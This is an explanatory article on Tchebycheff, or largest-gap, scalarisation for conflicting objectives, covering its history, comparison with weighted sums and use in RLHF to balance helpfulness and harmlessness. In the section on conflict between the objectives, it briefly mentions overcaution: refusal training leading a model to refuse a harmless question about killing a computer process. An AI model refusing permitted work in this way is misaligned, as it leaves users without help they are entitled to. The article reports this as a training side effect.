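# Minimising the largest gap across conflicting objectives

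## What does it mean to judge a solution by its largest gap?

The largest-gap criterion is a rule for choosing one solution when several objectives conflict. An objective is a quantity that someone wants to make as good as possible, such as a car's fuel economy or a language model's score for helpful answers. A solution's gap on an objective is the amount by which it falls short of the best value that any available solution attains on that objective. The chosen solution is the one whose largest gap is smallest.

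The rule is old, and in optimisation it is called Tchebycheff (or Chebyshev) scalarisation, where scalarisation means turning several objectives into one number that an algorithm can optimise. A close relative in decision theory is called minimax regret. Machine learning researchers took up the rule late. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as long familiar to specialists but rare in gradient-based training, the step-by-step method used for modern neural networks, because taking a maximum makes the function non-smooth.

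### Conflict and the Pareto front

Two objectives conflict when no single solution is best on both. Even then, one solution can dominate another, meaning that it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. There is no reason to choose the dominated solution when the better one is available. A solution is Pareto optimal if no available solution dominates it, and weakly Pareto optimal if no available solution is strictly better on every objective. The second condition is weaker, so it may still be possible to improve a weakly Pareto optimal solution on some objectives without making it worse on the others. The objective values of all the Pareto optimal solutions make up the Pareto front, which is typically a curve for two objectives and a surface for three.

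Dominance removes the plainly bad options but cannot choose among the points on the front, because moving from one to another always gains something and loses something else. The problem gets worse as the number of objectives grows. Yu and Leitmann (1974), in *Compromise Solutions, Domination Structures, and Salukvadze's Solution*, point out that with six objectives, the changes that Pareto dominance counts as worse fill only 1/64 of the space of possible changes. Another 1/64 counts as better, and the rest are trade-offs that dominance cannot rank.

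Picking one point from the front therefore takes a further judgement about how to trade the objectives against each other, and the largest-gap criterion expresses one such judgement as a formula. Yu and Leitmann were wary of how much such rules assume, because the rules rank far more pairs of outcomes than Pareto dominance does, and possibly more than the decision-maker's known preferences support.

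### The definition

Write $f_i(x)$ for the score of solution $x$ on objective $i$, with higher scores better, and $f_i^*$ for the best score that any available solution attains on that objective. The list of best scores $(f_1^*, \dots, f_m^*)$ is the ideal point. Yu and Leitmann also call it the utopia point, which is fair, since usually no solution reaches it. The gap of $x$ on objective $i$ is

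$$g_i(x) = f_i^* - f_i(x),$$

which is never negative. For a loss, where lower is better, the sign reverses: the gap is $f_i(x) - f_i^*$, with $f_i^*$ the lowest attainable loss. The criterion is then

$$\min_x \; \max_i \; w_i \, g_i(x),$$

where each $w_i$ is a positive weight. The formula reads from the inside out. For a given $x$, multiply each gap by its weight and keep only the largest result. Then search for the $x$ that makes this largest result as small as possible.

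### A worked example

Suppose a team scores three versions of a language model from 0 to 100 on helpfulness and on harmlessness.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Helpfulness gap | Harmlessness gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 68 | 68 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| C | 50 | 90 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The best helpfulness score is A's 90 and the best harmlessness score is C's 90, so the ideal point is (90, 90), which no model reaches. With equal weights, the largest gaps for A, B and C are 40, 22 and 40. B wins because its largest gap is the smallest, although it is best on neither objective. B's average score is slightly below that of the other two, so a rule that adds up scores can fail to select it.

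The figure of 22 need not mean that B's training went badly. The largest of several gaps is zero only if all of them are zero, which happens only at the ideal point. If no available solution reaches that point, every solution has at least one positive gap, and for a finite list of solutions the smallest largest gap is therefore positive too. An infinite set could contain solutions arbitrarily close to the ideal point without including it, but Yu and Leitmann rule this out by assuming that the set of outcomes is compact. Here the smallest largest gap stays at 22 unless somebody trains a new model.

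The weights set how much a point of shortfall on one objective counts against a point on another. Only their ratio matters, because multiplying all of them by the same number doesn't change the ranking. If helpfulness has a weight of 2 and harmlessness stays at 1, the weighted gaps are 0 and 40 for A, 44 and 22 for B, and 80 and 0 for C. A is now the best choice, because its largest gap is 40 and B's is 44. The choice switches from B to A once the weight on helpfulness passes 40/22, or about 1.8.

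With three models on the list the choice has to jump. When solutions vary continuously it slides. Suppose the team could also train a model at every point on the straight line between A's scores and B's. With the same weight of 2 on helpfulness, the best model on that line scores about 75.8 on helpfulness and 61.6 on harmlessness. Its gaps are 14.2 and 28.4, and after weighting both come to 28.4. A step towards A would widen the harmlessness gap, and a step towards B would widen the helpfulness gap, so neither step pays. Lin and colleagues state this as a general pattern: under mild conditions, all the weighted gaps are equal at the optimum. A weight twice as large buys a gap half the size, and someone who knows what ratio of shortfalls is tolerable can write that ratio straight into the weights. (Weights also have to absorb differences of unit, since rescaling an objective has the same effect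 as changing its weight.)

### The ideal point and the front are different yardsticks

Falling short of the ideal point is different from falling short of the Pareto front. Model A is on the front, since neither B nor C dominates it. Its distance to the front is therefore zero, but its largest gap is still 40. A fourth invented model, D, scores 66 on both objectives. B dominates D, so a team that deployed D instead of B would lose two points on each objective. Yet D's largest gap is 24, well below A's.

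Distance to the Pareto front measures the improvement still available without making any objective worse. A gap from the ideal point also includes the shortfall that is unavoidable because the objectives conflict. A training method can therefore reach the Pareto front and still produce a model with a very large gap on one objective.

The criterion would never pick D while B is available, because B is better on both objectives. But it can fail to rule out a dominated solution when there is a tie. A model E that scores 68 and 75 would dominate B, but both would have a largest gap of 22, so the criterion alone could not separate them. Lin and colleagues report the theoretical result that a solution with the smallest largest weighted gap is always weakly Pareto optimal, and is Pareto optimal if no other solution ties with it.

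### Policies, rewards and why the two goals pull apart

In the training of language models, helpfulness and harmlessness are the standard example of competing objectives. The solution $x$ in this setting is a policy: the model seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. A reward model is a second model, which developers train on human or AI judgements so that it scores responses on one objective. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts the policy so that its responses earn high scores from a reward model. Reward models are imperfect, and a policy that chases the score without limit tends to drift into text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy away from a reference policy, which is usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. (KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence,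 a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.) Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(q, y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $q$, $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy and $\beta$ sets the size of the charge. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same penalised goal but needs no separate reward model. It works from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the reference policy as the baseline.

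Helpfulness and harmlessness do not conflict on many prompts. A good recipe, for example, is both helpful and harmless. They conflict on requests where a complete answer could do damage. If a user asks how to open a locked car, a clear explanation would help a thief as much as an owner who left the keys inside. Someone judging helpfulness will tend to prefer the explanation, while someone judging harmlessness will tend to prefer a refusal or the number of a locksmith. The second judge would rate a model that refused everything very highly, but the first would find it useless. The conflict also affects innocent requests, because the same parameters produce all of a model's responses. Training on refusals can make a model refuse to answer a question about how to kill a frozen process on a computer.

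To apply the criterion here, one can take $f_1$ to be a policy's average helpfulness reward and $f_2$ its average harmlessness reward. The ideal point then combines the $f_1$ value of a policy trained only for helpfulness with the $f_2$ value of a policy trained only for harmlessness. The developer has to estimate both values.

### Where the rule comes from

The habit of judging a choice by its shortfall from the best available one goes back to mid-century statistics. The statistician Abraham Wald had advocated choosing the decision whose worst possible cost is lowest. Savage (1951), in *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, offered the rule now familiar as minimax regret. Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, present it as a response to the apparent conservatism of Wald's approach. They define the regret of decision $x$ in state of the world $p$ as its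 cost there minus the lowest cost that any decision could have achieved there:

$$R(x,p) = f(x,p) - \min_{x'} f(x',p).$$

One then picks the decision whose largest regret across the states considered is smallest. With objectives in place of states, this is the largest-gap criterion with equal weights. If A, B and C were three crops and the two columns of scores were harvests in a dry year and a wet year, Savage's rule would pick B by the same arithmetic. The interpretation differs because the farmer will experience only one of the two regrets, depending on the year, whereas a deployed model has both gaps at once.

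Operations researchers came to the idea through goal programming, which Charnes, Cooper and Ferguson began in 1955. The decision-maker sets a target for each objective, and the method penalises unwanted deviations from those targets. Earlier versions either ranked the deviations by priority or added them up with weights. In 1976 Flavell proposed minimising the largest deviation instead. This version is called Chebyshev (or Tchebycheff) goal programming, after the Chebyshev norm, which measures a list of numbers by its largest absolute entry. A target can be any value the decision-maker would find satisfactory, but if every target is set at the best attainable value, Flavell's rule is the same as the largest-gap criterion.

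For the weighted formula, Lin and colleagues cite Bowman (1976) and Steuer and Choo (1983). Bowman studied how the Tchebycheff norm relates to the efficient frontier (another term for the Pareto front). Steuer and Choo built an interactive procedure on the norm. A computer draws weights at random, finds the point on the front closest to the ideal point for each draw, and presents a well-spread selection to the decision-maker. Each later round covers a smaller part of the front. The weights are used to explore the front and need not express anyone's settled view of which objectives matter more.

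The broadest framework began with groups of people. Yu (1973), in *A Class of Solutions for Group Decision Problems*, treated each objective as the utility of one member of a group and defined the group's regret as the distance between a decision's outcome and the utopia point. Zeleny published a chapter in the same year under the title "Compromise Programming", and the name is still in use: Salas-Molina, Pla-Santamaria and colleagues (2023), in *Geometric compromise programming*, describe the method as minimising distances to an ideal point that is usually out of reach. "Distance" can mean several things here, and Yu and Leitmann cover them with a single formula,

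$$R_p(x) = \Big( \sum_i g_i(x)^p \Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \ge 1,$$

where $p$ is now a number that the analyst chooses. At $p = 1$ the formula adds up the gaps. At $p = 2$ it gives ordinary straight-line distance, the version that Salukvadze had put forward for control problems. As $p$ grows, the largest gap accounts for more and more of the result, and in the limit $p = \infty$ nothing else counts. That limit is the largest-gap criterion.

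In the example, A and C are at distance 40 from the ideal point whatever the value of $p$. B's distance is 44 at $p = 1$, about 31 at $p = 2$, and 22 as $p$ goes to infinity, so B is the farthest of the three at $p = 1$ but the closest in the other two cases. For two objectives, and under a convexity condition on the attainable outcomes, Yu and Leitmann report that raising $p$ lowers the total score and shrinks the largest gap. Under these conditions, the choice of $p$ sets the balance between the good of the group and the complaint of its worst-treated member. Freimer and Yu (1976), in *Some New Results on Compromise Solutions for Group Decision Problems*, constructed an example to show that such results are almost impossible to obtain with more than two objectives.

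## How does the criterion differ from a weighted sum?

The usual way to combine several objectives is to multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. The technical name for this weighted sum is linear scalarisation:

$$\max_x \; \sum_i w_i f_i(x).$$

The weighted-sum formula leaves out the ideal point, but including it would not change which solution is chosen. The best scores $f_i^*$ are constants, so maximising the weighted sum of scores also minimises the weighted sum of gaps. Both criteria can therefore be calculated from the same weighted gaps. The weighted sum adds them up, while the largest-gap criterion uses only the largest.

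### Compensation

A weighted sum lets a gain on one objective offset a loss on another. With weights of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on harmlessness, one extra point of helpfulness offsets a loss of 1.5 points of harmlessness. This ratio is the same at every score, so a fall in harmlessness from 20 to 18.5 lowers the sum by the same amount as a fall from 90 to 88.5.

Under the largest-gap criterion, no gain on one objective can make up for a loss on another that raises the largest gap. Model B from the earlier example scores 68 on both objectives and has a gap of 22 on each. Suppose a change to its training would raise helpfulness to 90 and lower harmlessness by one point. The largest gap would rise from 22 to 23, so with equal weights the change makes the model worse by this criterion. By a weighted sum, the change would be an improvement unless harmlessness had at least 22 times the weight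 of helpfulness.

The two rules also disagree about the original three models, where A scored (90, 50), B scored (68, 68) and C scored (50, 90). No weights make a weighted sum choose B. If helpfulness has weight $w$ and harmlessness has weight $1-w$, the sums are $50+40w$ for A, 68 for B and $90-40w$ for C. A's sum is at least 70 when $w$ is 0.5 or more, and C's is at least 70 when $w$ is 0.5 or less, so one of them always beats B.

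| Weight on helpfulness | Weighted sums of A, B, C | Choice | Largest weighted gaps of A, B, C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 62, 68, 78 | C | 28, 15.4, 12 | C |
| 0.4 | 66, 68, 74 | C | 24, 13.2, 16 | B |
| 0.5 | 70, 68, 70 | A or C | 20, 11, 20 | B |
| 0.6 | 74, 68, 66 | A | 16, 13.2, 24 | B |
| 0.7 | 78, 68, 62 | A | 12, 15.4, 28 | A |

The largest-gap criterion selects B for any helpfulness weight between about 0.355 and 0.645. A weighted sum switches from C to A at 0.5 and never selects B, even if a developer tunes the weight to find a balanced model.

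### Straight lines and right angles

On a chart with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical axis, solutions with the same weighted sum lie on a downward-sloping straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Maximising the sum means sliding this line up and to the right as long as it still touches an attainable point. The segment from A to C passes through (70, 70), just beyond B. At least one of A and C therefore lies beyond any such line through B, so the line can always slide further.

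The largest weighted gap has right-angled contours. For a given level $c$, the solutions with no weighted gap above $c$ fill a rectangle with its top right corner at the ideal point and its bottom left corner at $(f_1^* - c/w_1,\ f_2^* - c/w_2)$. Minimising the largest gap means reducing $c$, which shrinks the rectangle, for as long as it contains an attainable point. With both weights at 1, the rectangle excludes A and C once $c$ falls below 40, but it contains B until $c$ reaches 22, when its bottom left corner is exactly at B. The corner can touch a point in a dent in the front, where the straight contour of a weighted sum would touch the points on either side first.

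A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside the set. When the attainable scores form a convex set, the front bulges towards the ideal point, and each point on the front lies on a line that has the whole attainable set on one side. Where the front dents inwards, there is no such line. Lin and colleagues report, citing Das and Dennis (1997), that a weighted sum finds only solutions on the convex hull of the front (the boundary of the smallest convex region that contains it) and misses those on the non-convex parts, so trying more weights does not help.

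Even if the dent were so shallow that B scored 69.9 on both objectives, B would still lose for every choice of weights. At 71 on both, it would win, but only for helpfulness weights between 0.475 and 0.525.

### Why some weights reach every Pareto optimal point

Every largest-gap solution is weakly Pareto optimal. Lin and colleagues report the converse, which goes back to Choo and Atkins (1983): every weakly Pareto optimal solution minimises the largest weighted gap for some choice of weights. Suitable weights can therefore reach the whole front, including any dents.

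The proof is short. Move the ideal point slightly beyond the best attainable values, so that every gap is positive. To reach a given weakly Pareto optimal solution $\bar{x}$, set

$$w_i = \frac{1}{g_i(\bar{x})}.$$

Every weighted gap of $\bar{x}$ then equals 1. Suppose another solution $x$ had a largest weighted gap below 1. Then $g_i(x) < g_i(\bar{x})$ for every $i$, so $x$ is strictly better than $\bar{x}$ on every objective, which contradicts the weak Pareto optimality of $\bar{x}$.

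The earlier result follows from the same argument in reverse. If some solution were strictly better than $x$ on every objective, each of its weighted gaps would be smaller than the corresponding gap for $x$, so $x$ would not minimise the largest gap.

For a model that scores 80 and 62, the gaps are 10 and 28, so the recipe gives weights in the ratio 28 to 10, or about 0.74 and 0.26. Because the recipe uses the gaps of the target solution, it proves that the right weights exist but cannot be used to find them before that solution is known.

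### Ties, and the augmented form

The word "weakly" in the theorem reflects a defect in the criterion, as the earlier tie between B and model E (68 and 75) shows. An algorithm that minimises the largest gap may stop at B, which scores seven points lower than E on harmlessness and no higher on any other objective.

The loss can be much bigger than that. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which studies reinforcement learning with several rewards, gives an example with five options. One option earns rewards of 0.8 and 0.7, the best available value of each, and another earns 0.8 and 0.2. If the ideal point is set 0.01 above the best available value of each reward, the two options tie once the first reward has at least 51 times the weight of the second, even though they differ by 0.5 on the second reward.

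A weighted sum does not have this problem as long as every weight is positive. If one solution dominates another, it has the higher sum, so a dominated solution can never win. The standard repair for the largest-gap criterion borrows this property by adding a small sum of gaps to the maximum. This is the augmented form:

$$\min_x \; \Big[ \max_i \, w_i \, g_i(x) + \rho \sum_i g_i(x) \Big],$$

where $\rho$ is a small positive number. With unit weights and $\rho = 0.01$, B comes to $22 + 0.44 = 22.44$ and E to $22 + 0.37 = 22.37$, so E wins. The same thing happens in general. A dominating solution has no larger a maximum and a strictly smaller sum, so the augmented form never selects a dominated solution.

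The added term restores a little compensation between objectives. At $\rho = 0.01$ with unit weights, widening the largest gap by one point raises the criterion by 1.01, and narrowing another gap by one point lowers it by 0.01. The augmented form therefore accepts a loss on the worst objective if the gain on another is more than 101 times as large. On a continuous front, this can make points with very steep trade-offs unreachable. For a finite list of candidates, a small enough $\rho$ only breaks ties.

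### What happens when a policy can randomise

The case against weighted sums has assumed that the front has a dent, but a language model's front may not have one, because a language model is a policy and a policy can randomise. Suppose a developer flips a fair coin for every request and answers with A on heads and C on tails. The average score is 70 on both helpfulness and harmlessness. This mixture dominates B, so B is no longer on the front. Coins with other biases produce the rest of the segment from A to C, which removes the dent.

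Qiu and colleagues prove a general version for decision problems with finitely many states and actions. If policies may randomise, the set of attainable average scores is a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners, so every Pareto optimal policy maximises some weighted sum with positive weights. If policies must be deterministic, some Pareto optimal policies may not maximise any weighted sum, but the largest-gap criterion still reaches all Pareto optimal policies.

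Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, carry the argument over to language models. Their method trains a single model that takes the weights as an input, so a user can ask for a different balance without retraining. They prove that it recovers the entire Pareto front for almost every choice of weights, and that this holds whether training combines the objectives by a weighted sum or by the largest gap. The theorem has two assumptions:

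- For any weights, the model can push the combined objective to its maximum.
- The model can represent every probability distribution over responses.

The second assumption, that a model can represent any distribution, makes the set of attainable scores convex, because the model can represent any random mixture of two policies. Each point on the front then has a line that touches the set there without cutting through it, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

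For the largest gap, the proof relies on a lemma adapted from Choo and Atkins. The lemma uses the term "Pareto optimal", whereas the version in Lin and colleagues uses "weakly Pareto optimal". B's tie with E shows that the weaker term is correct. Suitable weights can still reach every point on the front, but a given choice of weights may also return a solution that is not on it.

The proof also assumes that a mixture's score equals the average of the two policies' scores. This is true for average rewards. With a KL penalty, the mixture scores at least as well as the average, because its divergence from the reference policy is never more than the average of the two divergences. This can only move the front outward, so the conclusion still holds. DPO's objective depends on the ratio between the probabilities of two responses, for which neither the equality nor the inequality holds in general.

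### Flat stretches

Even when a weighted sum can reach every point, it may give little control over which one it selects. A policy that uses A with probability $p$ and C otherwise has average scores of $50+40p$ on helpfulness and $90-40p$ on harmlessness. At equal weights the weighted sum is 70 for every $p$, so A, C and all their mixtures tie. Any helpfulness weight above 0.5, such as 0.51, selects A alone, and any weight below 0.5, such as 0.49, selects C alone, so no weight singles out the even mixture or any other.

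Qiu and colleagues' main argument against weighted sums for randomised policies is that all the policies on a flat part of the front share the same weights. A developer who wants a particular one would have to find all the tied solutions and then choose among them.

Minimising the largest weighted gap selects a single mixture. A policy that uses A with probability $p$ has gaps of $40(1-p)$ and $40p$. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, the larger weighted gap is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at $p = w$. So a weight of 0.3 on helpfulness selects the policy that uses A 30% of the time, and a small change in the weight produces a small change in the policy.

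Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, show the effect in a small planning problem with four states, two actions and two objectives. Across 100 weightings, the weighted sum returned only the corners of the front, although the attainable set was convex. Smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation, a differentiable approximation to the largest weighted gap, spread its solutions along the front. Kubo et al. also prove that, on a convex polytope, the smooth version gives exactly one point for each set of positive weights. If every weight stays above some fixed minimum, that point moves continuously and at a bounded rate as the weights change.

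For RLHF the KL penalty takes some of the force out of this objection. With the penalty, the best policy under a weighted sum has an explicit formula, which Zhong and colleagues use in an appendix:

$$\pi(y \mid q) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid q)\, \exp\!\Big( \tfrac{1}{\beta} \sum_i w_i \, r_i(q,y) \Big),$$

with weights that add up to 1. Each weighting now has a single best policy, and exact ties disappear. How well a developer can steer by the weights still depends on $\beta$. Take a prompt with two possible responses, one with A's scores and one with C's, which the reference policy produces equally often. At $\beta = 5$, raising the helpfulness weight from 0.5 to 0.55 raises the probability of the A-like response from 50% to 69%. At $\beta = 1$ the same change raises it to 98%. A light penalty therefore brings back most of the jump.

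### The weighted sum inside the largest gap

When the attainable set is convex, the two rules are closer than the example of A, B and C suggests. The largest of several numbers equals their highest possible weighted average, since nothing beats putting all the weight on the largest. So the criterion is the same as

$$\min_{\pi} \; \max_{u} \; \sum_i u_i \, w_i \, g_i(\pi),$$

where the $u_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1. Qiu and colleagues use this form as the basis of their learning algorithm, with an extra inner step that estimates the best attainable values along the way.

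The formula describes a game. One player picks a policy and the other picks the weights $u$ that make that policy look worst. If the policies may randomise, von Neumann's minimax theorem applies, and it makes no difference which player goes first. There is then a pair $(\pi^*, u^*)$ from which neither player gains by moving. In particular, $\pi^*$ has the smallest sum $\sum_i u_i^* w_i g_i$ of any policy. That makes it a maximiser of the ordinary weighted sum with weights

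$$v_i = u_i^* \, w_i.$$

Every largest-gap solution is therefore also the solution of some weighted sum. This still holds with a KL penalty, because each penalised gap is a convex function of the policy. The penalty also makes the result stronger, because each weighted sum then has only one best policy. Under ideal conditions, a developer who guessed the weights $v$ would train the same model with a plain weighted sum.

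In the example, with equal weights of 1, the lowest weighted sum of gaps that A, C and their mixtures can reach is $\min(40(1-u),\, 40u)$, where $u$ is the weight on helpfulness. The adversary maximises this at $u = 0.5$, where it equals 20, the same as the largest gap of the even mixture. Without mixtures, the order of play matters. If the adversary moves first, the value is still 20, because A and C are available. If the model has to be chosen first, the lowest achievable value is B's 22, which is higher by 2, the depth of the dent.

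So for convex problems the remaining difference is how the weights are set. In a weighted sum, the developer fixes $v$ in advance as the exchange rate between points of helpfulness and points of harmlessness. In the largest-gap criterion, the developer fixes $w$, which sets a ratio between shortfalls, and the optimisation determines $v$ from the shape of the front. The two kinds of weight can differ greatly. In the example, doubling the helpfulness weight in $w$ moves the chosen mixture from (70, 70) to about (76.7, 63.3), but the implied exchange rate stays at one to one because the front between A and C is straight.

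### Where the equivalence fails

All of this depends on mixing policies freely. A real network has a fixed number of parameters, so the coin flip between A and C may have no close match among the policies it can represent. Averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their behaviour. A developer could send each request to one of the two models at random, but would then have to run both. Zhong and colleagues call their two assumptions easy to satisfy, which is plausible as an approximation for a large model. But training also has to find the best policy, and gradient descent on a neural network is not guaranteed to find it.

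A deterministic policy, such as a language model that always outputs its most probable next token, has one response and one pair of scores on a single prompt. The weighted sum can miss a balanced response for the same reason that it missed B. The problem shrinks over a large collection of prompts, because the policy can answer some prompts in A's manner and others in C's, so its average scores can reach much of the segment between them. For the largest-gap criterion, the difficulty with deterministic policies is computational. The algorithms in Qiu and colleagues rely on mixtures and the minimax theorem, and the paper leaves efficient learning of deterministic policies as an open question.

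A more awkward problem is that averages can hide large gaps in individual responses. Suppose a user asks which household chemicals are dangerous to combine. A-type answers explain everything, including how to produce the gas. B-type answers give only the dangerous pairs and the symptoms to watch for. C-type answers refuse. Judged by average scores, the coin flip between A and C does better than B, with a largest gap of 20 rather than 22. But no user receives a response that scores (70, 70). Half of the users get instructions for producing the gas, the rest get a refusal, and every response has a gap of 40 on one of the objectives.

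Kubo and colleagues set out the two ways of scoring such a policy in reinforcement learning with several objectives. The scalarised expected return averages the scores first, then applies the formula to the averages. The expected scalarised return applies the formula to each outcome, then averages the results. The order makes no difference for a weighted sum, but for the largest gap it reverses the ranking of the coin flip and B. The coin flip comes to 20 by the first method and 40 by the second, while B comes to 22 by both.

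The convexity results of Qiu and Zhong and their colleagues concern the first method. A model can have a small largest gap on average scores and still give reckless answers to some prompts and useless answers to others. If a developer cares about each response, randomising does not remove the dent, and B is again the best choice by the largest gap. The second method suits such a developer better, but Kubo and colleagues note that it is harder to optimise.

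### Experiments in reinforcement learning

The theory guarantees that suitable weights exist. Empirical results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed on whether a learning algorithm with a practical set of weights finds the front.

*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) compares the two rules in small environments with discrete states and actions. It uses a form of Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action in each state. In the first environment, Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine looks for treasure. More distant treasures are worth more, but the submarine loses a point with every step. The front has ten points and dents inwards. Shah and Jeewa trained the learner with eleven evenly spaced weightings and averaged the results over ten runs.

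| Method | Front points found (of 10) | Hypervolume (maximum 801.84) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 |
| Largest weighted gap | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |

Pareto Q-learning uses no weights and tracks a set of non-dominated solutions. Hypervolume is the size of the region of objective values that a set of solutions dominates, measured from a fixed bad point. It is a poor measure here because the weighted sum reaches 97% of the maximum hypervolume with only the two extreme points.

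The weighted sum behaved as the theory predicts. The largest-gap version's misses are more surprising, because each of the ten points has weights that would select it. The coarse grid of weights may explain some of the misses, but the learning algorithm seems to have contributed too. The third point differed from run to run, and Shah and Jeewa observed that the learner often found solutions during training and then lost them.

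One likely cause is that the learner applies the rule one step at a time, picking the action whose estimated future rewards minimise the largest weighted gap. Those estimates leave out the steps already taken, so these choices may not produce the policy that minimises the largest gap overall. Shah and Jeewa note that this form of Q-learning is not guaranteed to reach a Pareto optimal solution.

The order reversed in the paper's second environment, Four-Room, which has three objectives, one for each type of shape that the agent collects. Its true front is unknown. The weighted sum reached a hypervolume of 71.38, compared with 49 for the largest-gap version. It also found more distinct solutions (12 compared with 9 in one part of the paper, 14 compared with 11 in another), but they clustered around collecting one type of shape. The largest-gap solutions were more spread out but rarely scored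 well on all three objectives at once.

The Tchebycheff form has performed better with neural networks. Kubo and colleagues trained policies that take the weights as an input and ranked six methods by hypervolume on eight tasks with discrete actions. The weighted sum had an average rank of 4.25, where lower is better. Their two methods based on smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation averaged 3.00 and 1.75.

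The average rank of 3.00 is the fairer comparison with the weighted sum, because the method that ranked 1.75 also penalises each update for moving too far from the previous policy. The 95% intervals around 4.25 and 3.00 do not overlap. On expected utility, which averages how well the policies serve a range of preferences, the three ranks were 3.88, 3.50 and 3.12. Their intervals extend about half a rank or more on either side, so the evidence for an advantage on this measure is weak. Average ranks also do not show how large any of the improvements were.

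*GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation as more robust than weighted sums on non-convex fronts, but still limited where the front is also broken into separate pieces. Jiang, Wang and colleagues used this scalarisation to train a policy on resource-allocation problems modelled on running a city. In one problem with a broken front, an objective stays at zero until production passes five units. The policy often produced too little to pass this threshold, which wasted the resources it had used. Many of its solutions scored zero on that objective, although only one such solution can be Pareto optimal.

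Jiang and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the jumps between neighbouring points on the front, which are hard to predict from smoothly varying weights. If the front has breaks, a network that takes the weights as an input must change its behaviour suddenly at particular weights, whichever scalarisation is used.

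## Why measure the gap and not the raw score?

A weighted sum picks the same solution whether it adds up scores or gaps, but the difference matters to a rule that looks only at the worst objective. Applied to raw scores, that rule is maximin:

$$\max_x \; \min_i \; f_i(x).$$

Maximin picks the solution whose lowest score is highest, regardless of the best value $f_i^*$ attainable on each objective. With equal weights, the largest-gap criterion uses the same formula but replaces $f_i(x)$ with $f_i(x) - f_i^*$. The two rules agree whenever every objective has the same best attainable value. For models A, B and C, that value was 90 on both objectives, and both rules pick B.

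### When one objective has a low ceiling

Suppose the best attainable helpfulness is 60 and the best attainable harmlessness is 90. A team has two new candidates, labelled D and E as in the earlier examples.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Lowest score | Helpfulness gap | Harmlessness gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 58 | 62 | 58 | 2 | 28 | 28 |
| E | 50 | 85 | 50 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

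Maximin selects D, while the largest-gap criterion selects E. D scores 8 points higher than E on helpfulness and 23 points lower on harmlessness, but the loss doesn't affect maximin because harmlessness is still the higher of D's two scores. Maximin would even rank a model that scored 58.1 on both objectives above D. No model can score above 60 on helpfulness, so the top 30 points of attainable harmlessness, from 60 to 90, can never raise the lowest score. Maximin therefore favours gains on whichever objective has the lowest ceiling, even when little is left to gain there.

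Maximin also depends on where each scale has its zero. If the team adds 30 points to every helpfulness score, D becomes (88, 62) and E becomes (80, 85), and maximin picks E instead of D although neither model has changed. The gaps stay the same because the helpfulness ceiling also rises by 30.

With reward models this is a practical problem. Developers usually fit them with the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability that a judge prefers one response to another depend only on the difference between their two rewards. Adding a constant to every reward leaves all of these probabilities unchanged, so the preference data cannot settle where zero is. Comparing the raw output of a helpfulness model with that of a harmlessness model means comparing two arbitrary constants. (Subtracting the ceiling removes the constants, but it does nothing about differences in scale.)

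### Noise that no model can remove

Machine learning researchers met the same problem when they trained one model for several data distributions. Here each distribution plays the part of an objective, and the quantity of interest is the risk, meaning the expected loss, which should be low. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the highest risk across the distributions, so it is maximin with the sign reversed. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, proposed subtracting the lowest risk that any model in the class $\mathcal{F}$ could achieve on each distribution:

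$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \sup_{P} \Big[ R_P(f) - \inf_{f' \in \mathcal{F}} R_P(f') \Big].$$

One example has two sources of numbers. The first always produces 0.1. The second produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5. The task is to estimate both means with a single number, chosen from two available estimates, under squared loss.

| Estimate | Risk, constant source | Risk, coin-flip source | Highest risk | Highest regret |
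|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

DRO picks 0.6, which is above both means. The coin flips add 0.25 to the risk of every estimate on the second source, which makes the estimate seem to fit that source worse. If the estimate could be any number, DRO would choose 0.5, the mean of the second source, and give the constant source no weight. The regret rule would choose 0.3, halfway between the two means.

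Agarwal and Zhang also prove a guarantee for learning from $n$ examples drawn from one training distribution. Each test distribution reweights the training distribution so that no example becomes more than $B$ times as likely. For a bounded and suitably smooth loss, with high probability, the learned model's highest regret across the test distributions exceeds the lowest that any model in the class can achieve by at most a term of order $B/\sqrt{n}$. With squared loss and a convex class of models, the term shrinks to order $B/n$, whereas the highest risk under DRO cannot in general converge faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. The guarantee is relative to the best model in the class, so it does not help if every model in the class does badly on some distribution.

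Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, study the same objective for a finite list of $m$ distributions. They call it minimax excess risk optimisation, to avoid confusion with another use of "regret" in online learning:

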